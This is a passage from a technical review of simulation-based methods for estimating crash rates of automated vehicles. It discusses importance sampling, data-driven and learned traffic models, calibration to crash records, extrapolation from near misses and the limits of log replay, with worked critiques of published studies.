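Importance sampling accounts for only part of the 2,770-fold saving in the lane-change study. It cut the number of runs needed to estimate the conflict rate from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the saving comes from skipping the 7.64 miles that a car drives, on average, between two such cut-ins.

Both papers also show that the accelerated estimate converges to the one from ordinary simulation, which tests the reweighting but not the fitted model.

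### Action probabilities at each time step

A formula such as the lead-car equation assumes that behaviour has the same mathematical form in every situation. With enough data, a tester can instead count what drivers did in each situation. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, using about 8,200 hours of driving from two Michigan programmes, all in dry daylight at 20 to 40 m/s (about 45 to 90 mph).

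The simulated drivers have 33 possible actions: 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s², and a lane change to either side. For car-following, a table gives the share of recorded moments at which drivers chose each acceleration, for each combination of speed, gap and relative speed. Other tables cover free driving and four kinds of lane change. Every tenth of a second, the simulator looks up each vehicle's situation and draws an action.

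The probability of a whole episode is then a product over steps:

p(x) = p(s₀) × φ(a₀|s₀) × φ(a₁|s₁) × … × φ(a_T|s_T)

where s_t is the state of all vehicles at step t, a_t is the set of actions the other drivers take, and φ(a|s) is the probability of those actions in that state. The formula needs a Markov assumption, which is that the next action depends on the present state and on nothing earlier.

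A ten-second episode has 100 such factors, and if all of them vary, the likelihood ratio can be too erratic to use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, address this by changing the action probabilities only at a few critical moments, so that the factors for all other moments cancel. The simulator picks those moments using a stand-in model of the tested car. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the tested car is unsafe in situations that the stand-in handles well.

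The Markov assumption can make simulated failures far too rare even if every entry in the table is right. Suppose that 10% of drivers are too distracted to brake during the two seconds when they need to. A table records this as a 10% chance of not braking at each moment. If the simulator makes a new draw every tenth of a second, the chance of 20 such draws in a row is 10⁻²⁰, when it should be 10%. Yan and colleagues' tables could have this problem. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that all their vehicles share the same behaviour, so no simulated driver is consistently aggressive or cautious.

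The tables also have too little data in the situations that matter. At ten readings a second, 8,200 hours give 295 million readings. With 100 speeds, 115 gaps and, say, 20 relative speeds, the car-following table has 230,000 rows, or about 1,300 readings per row on average. But nearly all driving falls into a small share of the rows, and those that combine a short gap with a high closing speed may be empty. In situations without data, the simulator uses standard driver formulas.

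### The same car in two kinds of traffic

Yan and colleagues then compared their traffic with traffic from SUMO, an open-source simulator widely used among transport engineers. SUMO's vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a smooth acceleration from a car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. They calibrated the formula on data from one of the same two programmes, so the two kinds of traffic differ more in the form of the model than in the data used to fit it.

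The first test used the Hellinger distance to measure how well each model reproduced recorded speeds and gaps. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Traffic model | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO, Intelligent Driver Model | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO, Wiedemann 99 driver model | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Action tables straight from the data | 0.786 | 0.237 |
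| Action tables after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |

The uncorrected tables matched recorded speeds less closely than either version of SUMO, even though they came directly from recorded actions, because small errors at each step accumulated over the 15-minute simulations. To correct the tables, the researchers treated a vehicle's state as a Markov chain, which settles in the long run into a stationary distribution π that satisfies π = πP, where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They then searched for the action tables closest to the originals whose stationary speeds match the recorded ones. The corrected tables therefore match recorded speeds largely because they were chosen to do so. The frequency of lane changes is better evidence that the model is realistic, since the correction did not target it. Simulated vehicles changed lanes once per 4.86 km, compared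 with once per 4.45 km in an earlier study of real highways.

The vehicle under test was a simple simulated car that used the Intelligent Driver Model for its speed and a standard rule for changing lanes. It drove five million episodes of 400 metres in each kind of traffic. It never crashed in SUMO but crashed 276 times in the corrected table-based traffic, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per episode.

Chance cannot explain this difference. Zero crashes in five million episodes is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and 276 crashes give a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the two rates differ by a factor of at least 80. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to SUMO's vehicles following rules designed to avoid accidents. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) adds that engineers developed such rules to reproduce traffic flow, and that the rules'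 realism in conflicts is known to be limited.

The estimate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ may still be wrong. It amounts to one crash per 4,500 miles, whereas American drivers have a police-reported crash about once in 530,000 miles, according to the lane-change study by Zhao and colleagues. The tested car may have been that bad, or the simulated traffic may have been too dangerous, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The traffic was also unrealistically mild in one respect, since no simulated driver could brake harder than 4 m/s². The experiment is strong evidence that a crash-free record in SUMO is a poor indicator of safety, but much weaker evidence for any particular crash rate.

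### Learned traffic models

Tables become impractical at a busy roundabout, where each driver reacts to several others at once. Imitation learning replaces the table with a neural network trained to predict each vehicle's next action from the recent movements of all nearby vehicles. If the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, the probability of an episode is still the product of the probabilities at each step. Testers can also train an ensemble of networks with different weights and draw one network for an entire episode. This restores some of the consistency in a driver's style that is lost when each action is drawn independently.

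Imitation-learned traffic tends to crash too often, whereas SUMO traffic crashes too rarely. Small errors by the network move the simulated cars into positions that no recording contains, where its predictions are even worse. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that earlier simulators of this kind had crash rates well above those of real traffic and could run for only a few seconds.

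NeuralNDE learned from vehicle tracks that roadside sensors recorded at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. It uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with vehicles in place of words. The network predicts a normal distribution over the next movements of up to 32 vehicles. During training, a second network learns to distinguish simulated tracks from recorded ones, which helps make the simulation more realistic. The trained model matched ordinary driving but still crashed too often, so an added component steers vehicles out of most conflicts and lets through a proportion of them, tuned to match crash records. This tuning largely explains why NeuralNDE's rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre is close to the real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴.

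Research has since moved to larger generative models, many of them trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. In the standard benchmark, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. Some models generate each movement as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model generates text. Others use diffusion, which gradually refines random noise into trajectories. *RLFTSim* (2026) takes a traffic model trained by imitation and fine-tunes it with reinforcement learning on its own simulated episodes, so that it also trains on situations caused by its own errors.

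The choice between a token model and a diffusion model affects how a tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure. A token model gives the probability of every step, so the tester can compute a likelihood ratio. A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a trajectory, so the tester has to reweight its random input noise or use multilevel splitting, which requires only samples.

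Collisions are still far more common in generated traffic than in real traffic. *AutoWorld* (2026) cut the collision rate of earlier diffusion models on one dataset from 23.91% to 8.14%, whereas human drivers crash about once in a million miles. Such a model can supply varied traffic for finding faults, but anyone who uses it to estimate a failure rate has to decide which collisions to attribute to the tested system and which to the traffic. The estimate then depends on that judgement too.

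*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) found that SUMO, an older simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, remained stable over long runs of 60 seconds, while learned models drifted into collisions, wrong lanes and off-road driving. Liang counts SUMO's low collision rate as a strength, which it is for studying congestion, but it can also cause a safety test to record no crashes.

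*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) continues the Michigan approach. It still computes the probability of an episode under a Markov assumption, and it cautions that traffic fitted to naturalistic data may not contain dangerous events at their real frequency. The companion paper, *Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ simulated crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan records, but its method draws on crash-causation studies to represent human error.

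### Checks of fit

The most common checks compare simulated and recorded distributions of speed and gap, compute the likelihood of held-out recordings, or measure how far predicted paths deviate from real ones. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that path errors are still the dominant measure, despite growing evidence that they correlate poorly with simulation quality once the simulated vehicles react to each other.

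Likelihood has a different weakness, in that it is insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose real drivers brake hard in one time step in 100,000, and a model makes this 100 times too rare. The model's average log-likelihood on held-out recordings falls by only about 0.00004 per step. If it predicts everyday steps better than a rival model by 0.001 per step, it still scores higher overall, and a tester who chooses it gets simulated traffic in which hard braking almost never happens.

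As with sets of scenarios, a small distance between distributions only weakly limits the error in the probabilities of rare events. The corrected tables have a Hellinger distance of 0.197 for gaps between vehicles. A model could have that distance and still give zero probability to the most dangerous 7.6% of real gaps, though nothing suggests that the tables are that bad.

Waymo's benchmark for generated traffic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, is more thorough. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model generates 32 versions of the eight seconds that follow each recorded scene and is scored on how probable the real road users' behaviour is under those versions, across nine features. The features cover movement, interaction with others and position on the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that collisions carry extra weight.

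The benchmark cannot be used to distinguish a realistic crash rate from one that is ten times too high or too low. A car at 30 mph covers about 350 feet in eight seconds, so the 32 simulated versions of a scene add up to about two miles of driving per car. If the realistic rate is one crash per million miles, hardly any scene would contain a crash, even at ten times that rate. The benchmark also scores only some of the road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the selection favours those with long, unbroken tracks, which probably leaves out many who appear suddenly from behind an obstruction. The paper therefore adds its own count of abnormal events among all moving road users. For RLFTSim, the benchmark score is not an independent check, because the training process rewards the model for that score.

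A tester can get closer to the relevant behaviour by comparing the model with recordings only in close encounters. Yan and colleagues did this for NeuralNDE, comparing distances below 10 metres and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Close encounters are much more common than crashes, so recordings contain enough of them for a meaningful comparison. Another easy precaution is to repeat the test in different traffic, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does by running five driving systems against four kinds of surrounding traffic.

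### What the recordings leave out

Every fitted model is limited by its recordings, including where they were made. The lane-change, car-following and action-table studies all use data from the same Ann Arbor programme, as does *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, so agreement among them is weak evidence about traffic elsewhere. NeuralNDE's main dataset comes from a single roundabout, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan.

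The sample of drivers depends on whose behaviour the model describes. The 2016 studies modelled whoever happened to be driving in front of an equipped car, a fairly broad cross-section of local traffic. The 2021 tables describe the people driving the equipped cars, including 108 recruits aged 20 to 70. That group has no teenagers, who crash more often than most drivers.

Selection rules remove more cases. The car-following study by Zhao and colleagues kept only events longer than 50 seconds in which neither vehicle changed lanes and no other vehicle cut in between them. An encounter that ended after 20 seconds because someone swerved to avoid a collision would not qualify. The lead car also had to be within 90 metres, and at that distance the measured gap was off by around 10%.

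Random measurement errors make driving look more erratic than it is, so researchers smooth the data. Smoothing also removes real extremes. The car-following study averaged acceleration over 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, that average never exceeds 3.75 m/s². The regression method also gave less weight to outliers when estimating h₀, h₁ and h₂, and some outliers in lead-car acceleration data are likely to be emergency stops.

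The Waymo dataset raises similar concerns on a larger scale. Its processing software estimates each position from both earlier and later sensor readings. This smooths the tracks but can blur abrupt movements. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. They concluded that the dataset contains too few short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and too few abrupt decelerations. They also fitted a table of step-by-step transition probabilities to 775 recorded stops in the Waymo data, and 5 of the 38 stops filmed in Phoenix were highly improbable under it.

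Most of that comparison concerns the taxis' own driving, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in city, software version and measurement could explain part of the result. Their evidence on human drivers is more relevant to modelling other road users, but it is mixed. Human drivers' headways at green lights did not differ significantly between the Waymo data and the Phoenix footage. They did differ from those in a 2005 study of three American intersections, where the second car in a queue followed the first after 2.31 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data. If the dataset does overstate headways, models trained on it will generate traffic with gaps that are too long and probably underestimate failure rates. The dataset's age adds to the uncertainty, as Waymo has added no new driving since 2021. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that 71.7% of the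 traffic-signal states in the raw data are missing or unknown. Unless these are repaired, models are often trained on driving at junctions with no record of whether the light was red.

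## Making rare behaviour in the model realistic

Ordinary driving contains too few crashes for better recordings alone to make simulated crashes realistic. The Michigan action tables draw on 8,200 hours of driving at 45 to 90 mph, or about half a million miles, and American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash in that distance. A model fitted to those hours has hundreds of millions of examples of normal driving and almost none of a collision.

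Normal driving is also a poor guide to what people do in an emergency. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that when faced with a sudden obstacle, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and some freeze. Their reaction can determine whether a collision happens. Even SHRP 2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving over millions of miles, captured only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

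Li and colleagues also criticise simulators for varying physical conditions independently. This can make dangerous combinations, such as late braking on a slippery road in poor visibility, far too rare, as it can with scenario parameters.

### Heavier tails for ordinary behaviour

One simple repair is to replace the normal distribution in a driver model with one that has a heavier tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* uses a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration. It then measures how many predicted standard deviations separate the actual acceleration from the mean. The share of moments in which this deviation exceeds s follows a shifted power law:

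δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from the data. Across 18 sets of recordings, deviations beyond 5 were on average about 71,000 times as common as under a normal distribution. The power law came much closer, with an average ratio of 0.88.

The comparison with the normal distribution probably exaggerates the importance of the tail's shape. A normal distribution has a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ beyond five standard deviations, and 71,000 times that is about 4% of all moments. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4% that far out, and real accelerations would have much less, so the network must have predicted standard deviations that were too small. Actions that occur in one moment out of 25 are also part of ordinary driving, so a good fit there is weak evidence of how well the model represents the much rarer actions that cause crashes.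 The study's simulated crash rates are better evidence, because they were consistent with real statistics without any correction after the simulation.

### Adding human errors and matching crash records

The University of Michigan's two-part study of October 2026 uses crash records to set the frequency of rare behaviour. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* starts from traffic models fitted to ordinary driving and adds driver errors. At each time step, every simulated driver has a probability p of neglecting one of the six nearest vehicles for a time t. These lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. Each lapse covers many time steps, whereas redrawing the driver's action separately at every step would make two seconds of inattention almost impossible.

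The error types come from a federal survey of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to decision errors such as misjudging a gap, 11% to performance errors such as overcorrecting, and 7% to sleep-related causes. These are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often drivers make each error without crashing. The mechanism in *Part I*, neglecting a vehicle, is also narrower than this list. It resembles a recognition error, but a driver who misjudges a gap has usually seen the other car.

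The researchers then adjust the error probabilities to match crash records. Let A_ki be the contribution of error type i to the frequency of crash type k, and let I_i be the factor by which they multiply the probability of error i. If crashes increase in proportion to errors, the new simulated frequency of crash type k is

R̂_k = Σ_i A_ki I_i

A linear programme (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) finds the factors that minimise Σ_k |R̂_k − R_k|, where R_k is the recorded frequency. Each factor must lie between 0.5 and 2, because the proportionality holds only for modest changes. The researchers rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the process until the frequencies of the crash types settle close to the recorded ones.

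Suppose, using invented numbers, that inattention to the car ahead causes 8 rear-end and 2 angle crashes per 10 million miles, while inattention to crossing traffic causes 1 rear-end and 4 angle crashes. The simulated totals are 9 rear-end and 6 angle crashes, but the recorded totals are 7 and 13. An exact match would require halving inattention to the car ahead and tripling inattention to crossing traffic, but tripling exceeds the limit of a factor of 2 per round. The first round therefore uses factors of 0.625 and 2, giving 7 rear-end and 9.25 angle crashes. A second round with factors of 0.8 and 1.5 matches the recorded totals.

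*Part II* reports 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ simulated crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The simulation uses the road layout of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The researchers then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in this traffic for about 3,500 laps, using importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more common. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. Autoware received the true positions of all other vehicles, so this rate includes no perception errors.

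*Part II* describes Autoware's rate as about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The ratio may be smaller, because crash statistics usually count a two-car collision once even though it involves two drivers. If the Michigan figure counts collisions this way, the average driver's crash rate per mile is up to twice that figure, and Autoware's rate is about 500 to 1,000 times as high.

### What the match with records supports

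The researchers had adjusted the error probabilities to reproduce recorded crash frequencies, so the agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 mainly shows that the adjustment worked. *Part II* nevertheless treats it as confirmation that the simulated traffic is realistic. The simulated crashes also closely resembled those recorded in Ann Arbor when compared by road layout. This is somewhat better evidence, since *Part I* does not list road layout among the calibration targets.

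The 2% difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the recorded rate. According to Li and colleagues, police reports miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. The rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ also covers all of Michigan, including freeways and rural roads, while the simulated network is urban.

Many error models could match the same crash records. Suppose human drivers crash three times per million miles. A simulator could produce this rate with 300 short lapses per million miles, 1% of which end in a crash, or with 10 long lapses, 30% of which do. An automated car that brakes early might crash in 0.1% of the short lapses but in 20% of the long ones. Its estimated rate would then be 0.3 crashes per million miles in the simulator with short lapses and 2 in the one with long lapses.

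Another difficulty is that the records describe human drivers meeting each other. A collision between two cars often requires one driver to make an error and the other to fail to avoid it, so the crash rate depends on the product of the two probabilities. Suppose that real drivers make 300 dangerous errors per million miles and the other driver avoids a collision in 99% of cases, leaving three crashes. If simulated drivers avoid only 90%, calibrating the simulation to three crashes will reduce the errors to 30 per million miles. An automated car in this simulated traffic then meets only a tenth of the errors it would meet on the road, so its simulated rate of crashes caused by such errors is ten times too low.

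These problems matter less for Autoware, because a system that crashes every 330 miles is probably failing in fairly common situations. In the roundabout tests, for example, it took its right of way and reacted to aggressive drivers only once they had entered its path. Even if the simulated drivers made errors ten times too often, and every Autoware crash resulted from such an error, its corrected crash rate would still be at least 50 times the human rate. If an automated car were as safe as a human driver, its crashes would depend much more on other people's rare errors, so its estimated crash rate would be more sensitive to the error model.

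The crash rates already appeared in an earlier version of the study, from May 2025. Both versions also include a separate pass-or-fail test of 14 driving situations. Autoware passes six of the 14 in both versions, but its results differ on four of the 14 situations. In 2025 it failed the cut-in test, colliding in 14 of 46 cases, while in 2026 it passed all 36. The test cases also changed between versions, so the software may not be the only reason the results differ.

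Records of how individual crashes unfolded could help testers choose between error models. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a generator that uses such records. A vision-language model first picks a plausible conflict for an ordinary recorded scene, using federal statistics on crash types. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash, reconstructed from SHRP 2, and steers a diffusion model to follow that crash's timing.

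In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard in the last four seconds before the collision. CrashSim reproduces this pattern, whereas vehicles from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly accelerate into the collision. CrashSim is more realistic here partly because real crashes guide its generator. Its scenarios show what crashes look like but not how often they happen, so a tester still needs exposure data to calculate a failure rate from them.

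### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so testers can use them to estimate a crash rate without waiting for crashes. Testers first need a measure of how close each encounter came to a crash.

When one car follows another, time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, as in the lane-change study. At intersections, where vehicles approach at angles, researchers measure the distance between the vehicles' outlines along their direction of relative motion and divide it by their relative speed. Both versions assume the vehicles keep their current speed and direction. If the outlines would miss each other, the TTC is infinite.

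Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a shared stretch of road and another entering it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path 1.2 seconds before the car gets there, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET requires no assumption about future movements, but it applies only where paths cross. *Part II* cites research that treats a PET below 1 second as a serious conflict and one above 2 seconds as normal.

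Extreme value theory gives a formula for extrapolating from the distribution of near misses to crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) reports that Songchitruksa and Tarko used it in 2006 to link post-encroachment times (PETs) at urban intersections to right-angle crashes, without using crash records.

The usual method takes the lowest TTC in each encounter and reverses its sign, so that X = −TTC. Larger values of X are then more dangerous, and a crash corresponds to X ≥ 0. The analyst chooses a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters beyond it. As with extreme scenario parameters, the excess Y = X − u then approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, provided that the threshold is extreme enough:

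P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the probability falls, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). With a threshold of −1.5 seconds, a crash requires an excess of 1.5 seconds, so

crashes per year = n × (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where n is the number of encounters per year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at an excess of σ/|ξ|, and an end below 1.5 seconds means that the formula gives no crashes at all.

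Suppose that an intersection has two such encounters a day, or 730 a year, and that σ is 0.4 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Share of encounters that end in a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 17 |
| −0.10 | 0.91% | 6.6 |
| −0.20 | 0.098% | 0.71 |
| −0.25 | 0.0015% | 0.011 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Tail shapes of −0.10 and −0.20 are both plausible and hard to tell apart in a sample of near misses, yet their crash rates differ by a factor of nine. Out of 100 encounters, a shape of −0.10 predicts 26 with a time to collision (TTC) below 1 second and 6 with a TTC below half a second, while a shape of −0.20 predicts 24 and 3. A shape estimated from 100 encounters has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the difference between the two. An analyst who cannot justify a single shape can instead compute a worst case over several possible tails.

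The choice of threshold also affects the result, because including too many mild encounters biases the fit and keeping too few encounters makes it unstable. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* that analysts usually judge the threshold from plots or take a fixed share of the data, such as the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12%. Their method estimates the threshold together with the other parameters by fitting one distribution to ordinary encounters and a generalized Pareto distribution to extreme ones.

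Yue and colleagues tried five distributions for the ordinary encounters at three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. A lognormal distribution gave the most accurate crash estimates, and the new method as a whole did better than plots or quantile regression. But they chose among the five versions partly by how accurately each estimated crashes, so the lognormal version's accuracy may be somewhat overstated. Their method also leaves the shape uncertain. It initially treats every value between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and in the example above that range covers everything from no crashes to 154 a year.

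### Predicted and recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash frequencies predicted from simulated near misses with police records from 2021 to 2023 at five signalised intersections in Leeds. They simulated five hours of morning peak traffic at each intersection, using a learned traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of driving from 19 countries. They made one prediction by fitting the near misses from each hour separately and averaging the five results, and another by fitting all five hours together. The table shows crashes per year at four of the intersections.

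| Intersection | Recorded (95% interval) | Separate fits | Pooled fit | Counting simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

With separate fits, the predictions for all five intersections fell within the 95% intervals of the records. This is a weak test because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year everywhere would also have fallen within all five. A guess of 1 would have had a smaller average error (0.53) than the separate fits (0.61) or the pooled fit (0.56). The separate fits did correctly rank intersection d as the most dangerous, which is more encouraging. But at intersection b, the same simulated traffic gave 1.79 crashes a year with separate fits and 0.01 with a pooled fit.

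The published formula multiplies the crash probability of one near miss by the number of hours in a year, but not by the number of near misses per hour. The fitted parameters give predictions of roughly the published size only if that number is left out. The formula also treats every hour of the year as a morning peak. Including the number of near misses would raise the predictions and allowing for quieter hours would lower them, so their agreement with the records may partly be a coincidence.

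Five simulated hours were too few to estimate yearly crash rates at any of the intersections by counting crashes. One crash in five hours corresponds to 1,752 a year, so the only possible estimates were zero and multiples of 1,752. The counts of zero therefore provide very little information about the learned model, but the 27 crashes at intersection d are strong evidence that it crashes far too often there.

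Liu and colleagues also tried a rule-based traffic model in SUMO with its default settings. It produced no crashes, and its near misses gave predictions that were either zero or invalid. They point out that earlier studies had more success with the same rules after calibrating them to traffic at each site.

### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

Extrapolation relies on the assumption that whatever produces near misses also produces crashes, in a more extreme form. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes this as assuming that the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) reports that some researchers consider near misses and crashes to be separate kinds of event, while others think a near miss becomes a crash if nobody takes evasive action. The paper argues that traditional methods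 do not explain what turns a near miss into a crash, and proposes simulating driver errors explicitly, as the Michigan researchers later did.

The assumption can fail when some drivers are distracted. Suppose an intersection has 1,002 close encounters a year. In 1,000 of them, both drivers are paying attention and brake in time. In the other two, one driver is looking at a phone, and one of these encounters ends in a crash. Nearly all the near misses come from attentive drivers, and a curve fitted to them could give a crash rate of zero. More data on attentive drivers would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

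*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) cites two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: the two should have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Most validation studies check only the correlation, because investigating causes requires detailed work on individual crashes. A correlation can justify ranking intersections by danger, but it does not show that the same formula will work for a new kind of driver. Li and colleagues similarly consider near-miss measures reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

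An automated car is a new kind of driver. It might pass close to other vehicles with very precise control, producing many near misses but few crashes. It might also fail to respond at all in some situations while leaving generous gaps in the rest.

By PET alone, Autoware's behaviour towards vehicles merging into a roundabout resembled this second pattern. It collided in 102 of 222 test runs. In the 15 runs in which it gave way, the PET was at least 4.9 seconds, and when it went first without a collision, the PET was at most 1.7 seconds, with no runs in between. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so they do not represent normal traffic. The 15 runs that look safe by PET look less safe by TTC. *Part II* rates the lowest TTC in each of them as assertive or aggressive, the two least cautious of its five categories. An extrapolated crash rate can therefore depend on the measure of closeness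 as well as on the shape of the tail.

Near misses can still help to test a model that researchers have calibrated to crash records. In the earlier example, simulators with 30 and 300 dangerous errors per million miles both produced three crashes, but the first produced 27 near misses and the second produced 297. If testers leave near misses out of the calibration, they can compare the simulated frequency of near misses with recordings of real traffic, and reject error models that match the crash records but not the near-miss frequency.

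## Replaying recorded traffic or simulating traffic that reacts

In log replay, the other road users repeat recorded movements, so testers do not need to fit a behaviour model. The method takes few resources, and every replayed movement really happened. Reactive agents choose their movements during the simulation, in response to the tested vehicle and other road users. In one experiment, switching from replay to reactive agents cut rear-end collisions from 60 to 2 with the same driving software.

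### When replay stops being valid

A traffic recording captures how other road users moved around one driver. In replay, the system under test takes that driver's place. The scene stays realistic while the system follows the driver's path at the same speed, but if it deviates, the other road users still move as they did around the original driver.

A small departure from the recorded driving can cause a false crash. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 10 m/s with another car 12 metres behind at the same speed, and the tested system drives at 9 m/s. The replayed car behind closes the gap by a metre every second and hits the tested car after 12 seconds, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

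Replay can also miss a crash. Suppose the recorded driver waited behind the line at a junction while a car on the main road drove past. The tested system stops half a metre too far forward, and the replayed car clears its bumper by 30 centimetres. On a real road, perhaps one driver in 500 would swerve into the oncoming lane and hit someone. The failure probability of this encounter is 0.002, but replay gives zero however often the tester repeats it. Similarly, if a driver braked to let the recorded car merge, the gap opens at the same moment whatever the tested system does. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a system trained in replay can learn to wait for such guaranteed gaps instead of negotiating for space.

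In *SimNet* (2021), Bergamini, Ye and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division tested one planner (the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed) in both recorded and reactive traffic. A neural network trained on 1,000 hours of recordings generated the reactive traffic.

| Type of error | Log replay | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
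| Passiveness (failing to move when it should) | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were false crashes of the kind just described. In others, the planner failed to set off at a green light and the replayed car behind drove into it. Those crashes were also unrealistic, but a tester who discarded all rear collisions would have lost evidence of a real fault in the planner.

Passiveness rose by 92 cases, more than the number of rear collisions that disappeared. The researchers looked at individual scenes and found that the planner would not set off at a junction until the cars around it moved. This did not show up in replay because the recorded cars always moved off on time. But the figure of 124 may be too high, because the simulated cars came from a network with the same fault, so they and the planner could end up waiting for each other where human drivers would usually have gone.

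### What replay leaves out of the calculation

With the action tables, the probability of an episode was p(s₀) × φ(a₀|s₀) × … × φ(a_T|s_T), where φ(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the other road users take actions a_t when all vehicles are in state s_t. The failure probability was the sum of these products over all episodes that end in failure. The distribution of the other road users' actions depends on what the tested system has done so far, because each state s_t does.

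The recorded actions a*_t are a draw from φ(·|s*_t), which describes how people behave around the original driver in the recorded state s*_t. Replay reuses those actions in the new state s_t, where they should be drawn from φ(·|s_t). The two distributions match only while s_t equals s*_t, and even then each recording provides just one draw.

In principle, importance sampling could correct for this by giving each replayed run the weight

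w = Π_t φ(a*_t|s_t) / φ(a*_t|s*_t)

The false rear-end crash would get a weight close to zero, because hardly any driver holds a steady speed while closing in on the car in front. But computing the weight requires φ, and a tester who has φ can simulate reactive traffic directly.

The traffic model also has to be separate from the tested vehicle. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Waymo's benchmark for generated traffic, requires each entry to be split into one model for the self-driving car and another for everyone else. This lets a tester replace the car's model with a different driving system.

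### Car-following rules

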